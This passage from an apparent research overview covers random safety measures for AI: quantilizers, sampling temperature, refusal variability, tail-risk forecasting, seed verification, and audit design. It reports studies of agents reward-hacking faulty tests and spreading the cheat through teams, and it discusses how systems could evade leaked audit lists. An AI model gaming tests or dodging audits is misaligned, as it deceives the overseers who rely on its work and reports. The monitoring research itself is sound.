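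The penalty also needs no further randomness. Once the model has generated its answers, the choice among them is fixed, and the *N*-fold cap from best-of-*N* is still the only limit on any answer's probability. If the network doesn't detect that a harmful answer is unusual, generating more answers makes that answer more likely to appear and be chosen.

### The quantilizer's return

Sriraman and Block (2026) are more favourable to best-of-*N* in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure its *win rate*, the chance that its answer is better than an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half. They also judge the reward model by how often it picks the wrong one of two ordinary answers, rather than by the size of its errors. Under these measures, best-of-*N* with a well-chosen *N* is, up to a logarithmic factor, as good as any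 method that works by generating and scoring answers. It can still get worse if *N* is too large.

To prevent that, they fix a number *M*, generate *N* answers, and return one at random from the highest-scoring *N*/*M*. If *M* is 10 and *N* is 1,000, they draw from the top 100. This is Taylor's quantilizer with *q* = 1/*M* and a language model as the base distribution.

The bound still holds under the approximation. An answer that the model gives with probability *p* appears *Np* times on average among the *N* samples, and each copy has at most an *M*/*N* chance of being returned. The method therefore raises the answer's probability at most *M*-fold, however large *N* is. Sriraman and Block prove that the guarantee on the win rate doesn't get worse as *N* grows, and that the method can be as good as a well-tuned best-of-*N*. They expect best-of-*N* to remain the usual choice when there is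 no need to increase *N* freely, because *M* also needs tuning.

For safety, the choice of measure matters more than the tuning. A win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as an answer slightly worse than usual. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is disastrous and has the highest score. Best-of-1,000 returns it about 1% of the time, which lowers the win rate by at most about one percentage point. A quantilizer with *M* set to 10 returns it at most 0.01% of the time. If the disaster is a million times as bad as a normal loss, this reduction in risk far outweighs any difference in win rate.

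## Sampling temperature in language models

Best-of-*N* and the quantilizer both start from a language model's own probabilities. Temperature changes those probabilities, one token at a time. The model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

exp(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/*T*),

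where the sum covers all possible tokens. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software just takes the token with the highest score. With three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

| Temperature | First token (score 2) | Second token (score 1) | Third token (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

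Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities. At temperature 1 the first token is about 7.4 times as likely as the third, and at 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely.

### No setting limits the harm

Safety researchers use temperature mainly to vary a model's behaviour, both for best-of-*N* and in tests that estimate how often a model misbehaves. A theorem links a quantilizer's *q* to a limit on harm, but no such theorem exists for temperature.

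Temperature alone can't provide a guarantee. Suppose a model has to name a fictional criminal, and it gives a real person's name with probability 2% and each of 980 invented names with probability 0.1%. At temperature 0.5 the probability of the real name rises to 29%, and at temperature 0 it is 100%, because it is the most likely single name. Raising the temperature can also make harmful output more likely. If one token is almost certain and a harmful one has a probability of one in a million, a temperature of 2 makes the harmful one about 1,000 times as likely. The size of the change depends on the probabilities of all the other tokens, which differ at every step.

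Testers can't always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user requests. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message stating that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1.

### How much refusals vary

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five seeds at each. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. A prompt "flips" at a given temperature if its five answers don't all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

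Many of these flips were between refusals and partial answers. Across all 20 answers to each prompt, 24.9% of prompts flipped, but only 11.4% did if partial answers counted as refusals. The variation was concentrated in borderline requests. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that no label applied to 16 or more of the 20 answers, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. More variation didn't mean more compliance, since the models complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of answers, though Larsen suspects that some of those answers were too incoherent to be useful.

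For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of a single answer with the most common label among all 20 answers. The two differed for 7.6% of prompts. When the comparison used only the five answers at one temperature, they differed for 1.3% of prompts at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. The most common label is a questionable standard for safety, though, because a prompt that gets 19 refusals and one dangerous answer counts as refused, and a tester who sees only a refusal is counted as correct.

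### Why answers differ at temperature 0

Part of the 7.8% came from the judge, which was sampling at temperature 1. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the prompts at temperature 0, and for nine of those prompts the judge labeled the identical answers differently. The models' answers also varied, even though temperature 0 should remove chance completely. Llama gave five identical answers to 73% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 to only 18%.

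The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 again, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, shows that the order of additions varies mainly because the server handles different numbers of requests together. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common account attributes the variation to the unpredictable order in which a graphics card's many processors finish, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one card, gives exactly the same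 result each time.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and they diverged further from there. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. That software is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model.

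Rounding can change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at 50.0% or "butter" at 49.9%. A tiny error reverses the order, which may change everything after that word. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of graphics cards also affect answers at temperature 0, and that storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 greatly reduces this variation. A model that runs alone on a local machine avoids the batch problem, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that such a model repeats its output exactly when the seed is fixed.

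This kind of variation isn't deliberate randomization, because nobody sets its probabilities. They change with the server's traffic, so someone who tests the model when traffic is low can't calculate how often it will answer differently when traffic is high.

### What fixing the output changes

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a bad answer to each of 1,000 prompts and samples a new answer independently each time, one pass through the prompts produces about ten bad answers. A second pass produces about ten more, almost always on different prompts. After 100 passes, about 634 of the prompts will have had at least one bad answer.

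The developer could instead fix one draw per prompt, such as by computing the seed from the prompt's text. About ten prompts then fail every time, and the other 990 never do. The expected number of bad answers over 100 passes is still 1,000, but a single pass finds every failing prompt, so the developer can correct or block those ten. With fresh draws, blocking ten prompts would barely help, because each of the other 990 would still have a 1% chance of failing. But as with any fixed rule, anyone who finds a failing prompt before the developer does can reuse it. The developer also hasn't checked the draws for prompts outside the 1,000.

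Taking the most likely token at every step, as temperature 0 does, replaces the model's probabilities instead of fixing one draw from them. If those tokens lead to a harmless answer for each of the 1,000 prompts, the model gives no bad answers in the test. This is a real improvement if users also get temperature 0. If they get temperature 1, the model will give them about ten bad answers per 1,000 prompts, even though the tester recorded a risk of zero.

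Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that repeated sampling can produce harmful answers to many more requests than a single test would show. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, first always taking the most likely token and then sampling 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests in the first test, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% in the second. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The number of answers sampled can also change which model looks safer. Llama looked safer than Qwen 2.5 7B until there were about 1,000 answers per request.

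Much of this gap comes from the number of answers rather than the temperature, since a single answer at temperature 1 would also have missed most of these cases. The result also depends on the judge, because one that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag something for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

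### Forecasting rare behaviour

A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers probably won't appear in a test of 1,000 prompts, but it will appear about 1,000 times in a billion answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such cases before they occur. They don't just record whether one answer to a prompt was bad. They estimate the probability of a bad answer for each prompt, and look at how quickly the largest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows:

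1. Estimate the probability *p* of the behaviour for each test prompt.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher when *p* is higher.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in *n* should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

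The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −ln *p* by the same factor. If the largest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000, −ln *p* has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for 100,000.

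Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over increases of up to three orders of magnitude. When they used 900 requests about dangerous substances to forecast the largest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. Some misses must have been very large, because the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of the top ten.

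The method bases each forecast on only ten data points, so the result can depend heavily on which prompts happened to be in the test. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did, but people who want harmful answers adapt. Most of the experiments used a stand-in for harm, the probability of one particular answer written in advance, because it can be calculated without sampling. However, a model's answer can contain the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the largest probability would exceed one half.

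Angell and colleagues want to replace the stand-in with an estimate for harmful answers in general. They sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the copy. The reviewer used the same correction after giving risky outputs a higher audit probability. If the real model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 times and the copy gives it once in ten, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt may be wrong for similar prompts.

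The weights give a reliable estimate only if the copy gives the same kinds of bad answer as the real model. Suppose the real model gives two kinds of bad answer, each with a probability of one in 20,000, and the copy almost never gives the second kind. The estimate will then usually be about half the true total.

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *PosteriorBench* to test how well such copies reproduce a model's real misbehaviour. They sampled a billion answers from a small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and labelled them for seven behaviours that a program can recognize, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. This gave them 21 tasks in which the behaviour's probability was known, from about one in 100,000 to one in ten, and many real examples for comparison.

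No method produced faithful results with little computation. Adding an instruction to the model was quick, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, when they were still quite unlike the real examples. Training a copy on real examples caught up after about a million runs and kept improving. But for a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000, finding one real example takes 100,000 draws on average, and the methods were meant to avoid that much sampling. Xun and colleagues also confirmed that the more faithful methods estimate the probability of the behaviour more accurately. So for now, forecasters who want to measure harm directly have to choose between a lot of sampling and a shortcut that may miss some kinds of bad answer.

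Another approach keeps the model at temperature 0 and randomizes the prompts instead. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. The method divides a rare event into more likely steps. If 10% of prompts lead to answers of over 500 tokens, 10% of those prompts lead to over 1,000, and 10% of those lead to over 2,000, the probability of an answer of over 2,000 tokens is one in 1,000. Each step only requires estimating a probability of 10%, and the whole procedure can take as few as 200 answers. Because a program generates the prompts as sequences of tokens, the paper uses the results to compare models, not to predict what users will see.

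### The case for recorded seeds

Joshi and colleagues object to forcing a model to give one fixed answer to each prompt, because this hides the range of things it might do. Thinking Machines Lab wants answers that others can reproduce. Recording seeds can satisfy both, since a tester can sample 1,000 answers, each with a different seed, and later reproduce any of them.

It also lets an outsider check what a provider ran. A provider might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or have a fault it doesn't know about. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Most software draws a token by adding a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the highest total. In *DiFR*'s check, someone who has the seed and the model repeats this calculation.

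For example, suppose the three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0 get the random numbers 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the second token should come next. If the provider returned the first token, its total is 0.4 below the second token's, which is more than rounding would normally explain. At temperature 0.5 the totals would be 2.05, 1.75 and −0.15, and the first token would be correct, so the provider may have used the wrong temperature.

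When the provider and the checker used the same model, settings and seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the shortfalls over many tokens and could detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed, or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1. The temperature change was harder to detect in a larger model when the provider and the checker had different graphics cards. Checking a text takes less computing time than generating it, because the checker can process the finished text all at once.

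Without the seed, a checker can only test whether the answers look like plausible draws from the model. A provider could generate 100 answers and return the one that suits it best, and that answer would look plausible too. Recording the seed prevents this only if the provider committed to it beforehand, since otherwise the provider could try 100 seeds and record the most convenient one. But a user who knows the seed in advance and has a copy of the model can search for a prompt that will produce a bad answer. To prevent both, the provider can first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed, which fixes the seed without revealing it, and give the checker the seed afterwards.

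The seed alone isn't enough to reproduce an output. Cohere, which sells access to its models, warns customers that an update to a model may change what an old seed produces. The record therefore also has to include the model version, the software and the hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that with all of these fixed, outputs matched exactly in 10,000 runs across two machines. A different type of graphics card changed the scores by about one ten-millionth, so the paper proposes a separate group of checkers for each type.

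## How random safety measures combine

A company that runs AI agents may use several random safety measures at once, each thousands of times. Suppose two auditors each check a random 20% of a system's outputs. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one of them checks a given output is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If both use the same program and the same seed, perhaps because one copied the other's script, they pick the same outputs and cover only 20%. If they divide the work so that they never check the same output, they cover 40%.

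| How the auditors choose | Read by at least one | Read by both | Chance that the second reads an output the first skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 36% | 4% | 20% |
| Same seed | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Random split | 40% | 0% | 25% |

The last column matters if the first auditor's list leaks. Under the split, a system that puts its faults where the first auditor won't look still faces a 25% chance of a check. But someone has to draw up the split, and anyone who obtains the whole plan can avoid both auditors. With separate draws, no single list shows what both auditors will check.

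If two auditors read some of the same outputs, their results can be used to estimate how many faults they miss. Suppose that, among these shared outputs, one auditor finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The second auditor found half of the first one's 12 faults, so those 10 are probably about half of all the faults, or 20 in total. Together they found 16, which leaves about four that neither found. The estimate assumes that the two miss faults for unrelated reasons. Two AI reviewers built on the same model would probably miss many of the same faults, which would make the estimate too low.

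The auditors can get most of both benefits by reading mostly different outputs, plus a small random share that they both read. If both read the same 2% of outputs and each reads another 18% alone, they still cover 38%.

### Quantilizing each step or the whole plan

A quantilizer with *q* at 10% makes no action more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution. If an agent quantilizes each step of a three-step task separately, a sequence of actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

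Suppose an engineer releasing new software skips the tests, the review and the backup 10% of the time each, independently. A disaster happens exactly when all three are skipped, which is once in 1,000 releases on average. Skipping saves time, so an agent that ranks actions by speed puts it in the top 10% at every step. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws separately at each step therefore always skips all three, and disaster is certain. If the agent instead ranks complete plans for the release and draws from the top 10% of those, the chance of disaster is at most ten times the engineer's, or 1%.

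The factor stays at ten if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. If every skipped precaution does one unit of harm, the engineer causes an average of 0.3 units per release and the step-by-step quantilizer causes 3. The factor can exceed ten when harm requires a combination of steps, and a designer often can't rule out such harm. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers to behave poorly in repeated games.

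For tasks with many steps, Carey treats a whole policy, which covers what to do in every situation, as a single action. This keeps the bound at 1/*q*, but the agent optimizes much less because it draws from the best tenth of complete plans rather than the best tenth of options at each step. To get the same bound while drawing at each step, an agent would need a *q* of about 46% for three steps and about 98% for 100 steps, at which point it would hardly be selecting at all. The whole-plan bound also covers only one plan. If a disaster requires shortcuts in three separate projects, three separate draws can again make it 1,000 times as likely.

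If the harm depends on which situations the agent gets into and adds up over time, an intermediate option is to limit how much more often the agent reaches any situation than a person would. A computer can efficiently find the best policy within this limit, but it needs a complete model of the task.

Operators can also weaken a quantilizer's bound. If an operator asks a 0.1-quantilizer for five plans and picks a favourite, the chosen plan can be up to 50 times as likely to be harmful as one drawn from the base distribution.

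### Privacy losses

Privacy loss accumulates in a similar way under differential privacy. When δ is zero, changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε. Over *k* steps these factors multiply, so the values of ε add up. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) states the basic composition theorem that *k* procedures, each (ε, δ)-private, are together (*k*ε, *k*δ)-private. A hundred steps with an ε of 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000 and protects very little.

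The *advanced composition theorem* gives a smaller total in exchange for an extra failure probability δ′. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) gives the formula as

ε′ = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

For the same 100 steps and a δ′ of 0.00001, the first term is about 4.80 and the second about 1.05, so the total is about 5.9. The factor falls from 22,000 to about 350.

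The total is lower because the steps rarely all reveal information in the same direction. Suppose someone answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times, and each answer is true with probability 52.5%. Each answer has an ε of 0.1, because a true answer is about 1.1 times as likely as a false one. The evidence totals 10 only if all 100 answers are the same. Usually most of them cancel out, and the total is between about −0.5 and 1.5. The allowance δ′ covers the rare cases where they cancel much less.

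The basic theorem gives the smaller total for fewer than 29 steps at these settings, so a designer should calculate both totals. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) improved on both theorems, and the smallest possible total for the 100 steps is a little over 4.

According to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022), the noise in each answer must grow in proportion to the number of questions answered from the same data under the basic composition theorem, but only in proportion to the square root of that number under the advanced one. Asking 100 times as many questions therefore takes 10 times as much noise under the advanced theorem, rather than 100 times as much.

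Both theorems hold even when each question depends on earlier answers, but they require fresh noise for every answer. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients with a rare illness plus a random number, and does so again after one patient has left. If a fixed seed produces the same random number both times, anyone can subtract one figure from the other and learn whether that patient had the illness.

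### Smoothing in several steps

Randomized smoothing hides small changes to an image much as a private procedure hides changes to one person's record. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, use this similarity to certify classifiers that look at an image more than once. If the looks have noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, they count as a single look with a noise level σ given by

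1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two looks at an image, each with a noise level of 1, count as one look with a noise level of about 0.71. If the leading label has a 90% share, the certified radius is then 0.91, instead of 1.28 for a single look at noise level 1. Choosing the second look based on the result of the first doesn't reduce the radius any further.

Lyu and colleagues use the first look to find the part of the image that matters and the second to examine it more closely. If the overall noise level is 0.5 and the first look has a noise level of 1, the second needs a noise level of about 0.58. But if the second look uses only a quarter of the colour values, an attacker who may change each value by a fixed amount can move that part only half as far as the whole image. The second look then needs only half that noise, about 0.29, so the classifier gets a much clearer image.

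The saving depends on the limit applying to each colour value separately. If it applied to the overall distance instead, an attacker could concentrate the whole change in the part that the classifier keeps.

The method raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark that Lyu and colleagues built from CIFAR-10 to test adaptation, and by up to 7.7 points on recognizing features of faces. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points, so the benefit on ordinary photographs seems small so far. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) extends the same accounting to a diffusion model that cleans an image over many steps. It uses a *privacy filter*, which allows the noise levels of later steps to be chosen along the way, as long as the running total stays below a limit set in advance.

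### A thousand certificates

Each of Cohen and colleagues' certificates has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a thousand certificates contain at most one wrong one on average, whether or not the errors are independent. But independence affects how the errors are spread. If they are independent and each has the full 0.1% probability, the chance of at least one error in the thousand is 63%. If someone reuses the same noise patterns for every image to save time, the errors may cluster, so that most batches have none and an occasional batch has many.

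Someone who needs all 1,000 certificates to be right can lower the permitted error rate of each to one in a million. The chance of any error in the batch is then at most 0.1%. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, for example from 1.91 to about 1.82 with a noise level of 0.5 and 100,000 samples that all agree.

If a supplier certifies 1,000 images and advertises the one with the largest radius, that certificate is more likely than average to be wrong. The same applies if the supplier reruns the procedure on one image until the radius is large enough. An inspector should therefore ask how many certificates the supplier calculated, including those it didn't report.

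### Secret draws and recorded seeds

Different measures place different demands on who may know a draw:

| Measure | When others may learn the draw |
|---|---|
| Random audit | After the system has submitted its work |
| Smoothing certificate | After someone has chosen the image |
| Quantilizer facing an opponent | After the options and their scores are final |
| Language model sampling | After the answer, so that others can check it |
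| Differential privacy | Never |

If a company ran all of these measures from one seed to keep its records simple, a customer given that seed to check yesterday's answers could also predict tomorrow's audits and remove the noise from private statistics. It would be better to keep one master secret and use a cryptographic function to derive a separate seed for each purpose and each day. Revealing one derived seed would then give no practical help in calculating the others.

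Some safety measures conflict even when they use separate seeds. An outsider can check a language model's output by rerunning the model with its recorded seed, but can't check a private training run this way, because rerunning it would require the secret noise. The outsider has to trust someone who saw the run, rely on more elaborate cryptographic proofs, or test the finished model for leaks, though such tests may miss some.

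### Faulty and tampered generators

All these calculations assume that the random numbers have the intended probabilities. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested how tampering with the software that generates the noise affects smoothing certificates. They made small changes to a widely used generator, then certified 500 CIFAR-10 photographs.

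With the most effective tampering, the certified radius more than doubled for 18% of the images compared, and in one case it was 81 times too large. The classifier's accuracy gave little sign of the problem, and the standard randomness tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, didn't detect the tampering. An inflated radius is dangerous because changes to an image just outside the true radius often fool the classifier. Cohen and colleagues had found attacks for 53% of ImageNet images when they allowed changes of twice the certified radius.

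The attack requires access to the victim's software or computing service. This has happened in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a weakened random number generator that became part of an official standard and the default in a commercial security library. Guarantees can also fail by accident. According to Dahiya and colleagues, Ilya Mironov found in 2012 that rounding errors in textbook programs for adding privacy noise made the probabilities slightly wrong, which was enough to violate the privacy guarantee.

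Random numbers from physical sources, such as tiny fluctuations in electric current, avoid some of these problems but have others. Nobody can rerun the source to check a result, and a worn or damaged device may fail without anyone noticing. Mixing several sources is safer. If two people each roll a ten-sided die numbered 0 to 9 and keep the last digit of the sum, the result is fair as long as at least one die is fair and the rolls are independent. Cryptographic generators often combine physical and computed randomness for this reason.

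### Proving that a draw was fair

A fair draw may still look suspicious. If an auditor draws in secret, a company that is selected repeatedly may suspect a grudge, and outsiders may suspect favouritism towards a company that is never selected. Cryptographers have several ways to prove that nobody chose the result.

The auditor and the company can produce the draw together. Each picks a long secret number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it. Once both hashes are public, both sides reveal their numbers, and a program calculates the draw from them. Neither side can steer the result if the other chose at random. But whoever reveals last learns the result first and may claim to have lost the number. If the two sides then start again, a company can reduce its audit probability from 20% to 4% by doing this once whenever it would be audited. The rules should therefore require an audit if the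 company fails to reveal its number.

A public *randomness beacon* removes the need for this exchange. NIST runs one that publishes a new random number every minute. Suppose the company must submit its work by noon, and the draw uses the number the beacon publishes at 12:05. Nobody can then adapt the work to the draw, and anyone can repeat the calculation later. People still have to trust whoever runs the beacon, though several operators can combine their numbers so that one honest operator is enough.

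When outputs arrive one at a time and each needs an immediate decision, the auditor can use a *verifiable random function*. The auditor keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key in advance. For each output, the secret key produces exactly one random-looking number and a proof that it is correct. The company can't predict the number, and the auditor can't replace it with a more convenient one. But a dishonest auditor can still calculate the number early and warn a friend. None of these methods shows that the auditor read the selected work carefully.

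### Whether models choose to randomize

Ezaki and colleagues found that language models are bad at picking at random, but almost always follow a random number that ordinary software supplies. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether models recognize that they should use such a number. In the test game, two players each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In every round, both pick a horse they haven't used yet, and the faster horse earns its player a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy, though this isn't obvious from the rules.

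In each round, the program offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which it could use or ignore. The weaker models kept to their own plans even when the instructions stated that random choice was optimal. With this hint, the stronger models used the random horse more often, especially against each other. Against weaker opponents, they tended to ignore it and exploit the opponent's habits. This makes sense if the habits are real, but it also makes the stronger model predictable. The experiment was small, with five models and ten tournaments per pair, and all five are now well behind the best models.

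von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, trained small networks instead of prompting finished ones. A network had to read 20 items, with too little memory to keep them all, and then recall one of them. It also received a random seed, which it was free to ignore. If it always stores the same items, an opponent who knows this can ask for one of the others. If it uses the seed to decide what to store, every item has some chance of being in memory.

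Networks trained to reduce their average error did not use the seed, as expected from the convexity argument. They used it only when training gave much more weight to the inputs with the largest errors. The best of these networks had some chance of success on every input, and a majority vote over many seeds recalled almost everything. The vote runs the network many times, so in effect it has more memory than a single run.

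Ordinary training mostly rewards average performance, so a model is unlikely to learn to be unpredictable to an opponent. This is another reason to make the random draw outside the model.

### Faults that spread

Designers often estimate the failure rate of combined safety measures by multiplying the individual rates. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of faults. If they all run the same model and tend to miss the same faults, the figure may be close to 10%. Giving each reviewer a separate random seed for choosing outputs doesn't make their judgement any more independent.

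The faults themselves may also be connected. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could report the test, or break the rules by writing code just to pass it. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

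A missed fault can therefore do far more harm than one bad output, because other agents may treat it as permission. Catching the fault only partly solves the problem. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats went on to cheat. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help more than labelling it. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after two warnings.

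Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates in ordinary use could be very different. The models also varied a lot. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

When faults cluster within teams, an auditor is more likely to find one by spreading checks across many teams than by checking one team thoroughly. Suppose each team produces 16 outputs, and 5% of teams cheat on all of them while the rest never cheat. Checking all 16 outputs of one randomly chosen team has a 5% chance of finding cheating, while checking one output from each of 16 randomly chosen teams takes the same amount of work and has a 56% chance.

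An estimate of the fault rate can also go out of date quickly. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. An auditor who relied on a sample taken at the start would then have underestimated that share by almost two thirds.

An auditor who has found one cheater can also use the network's connections to find more. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Six checks on a known cheater's neighbours would find between two and three more cheaters on average, while six checks on agents without a cheating neighbour would find about 0.1. An auditor can use random checks across the whole network to find the first cheater, then follow that agent's links to find others.
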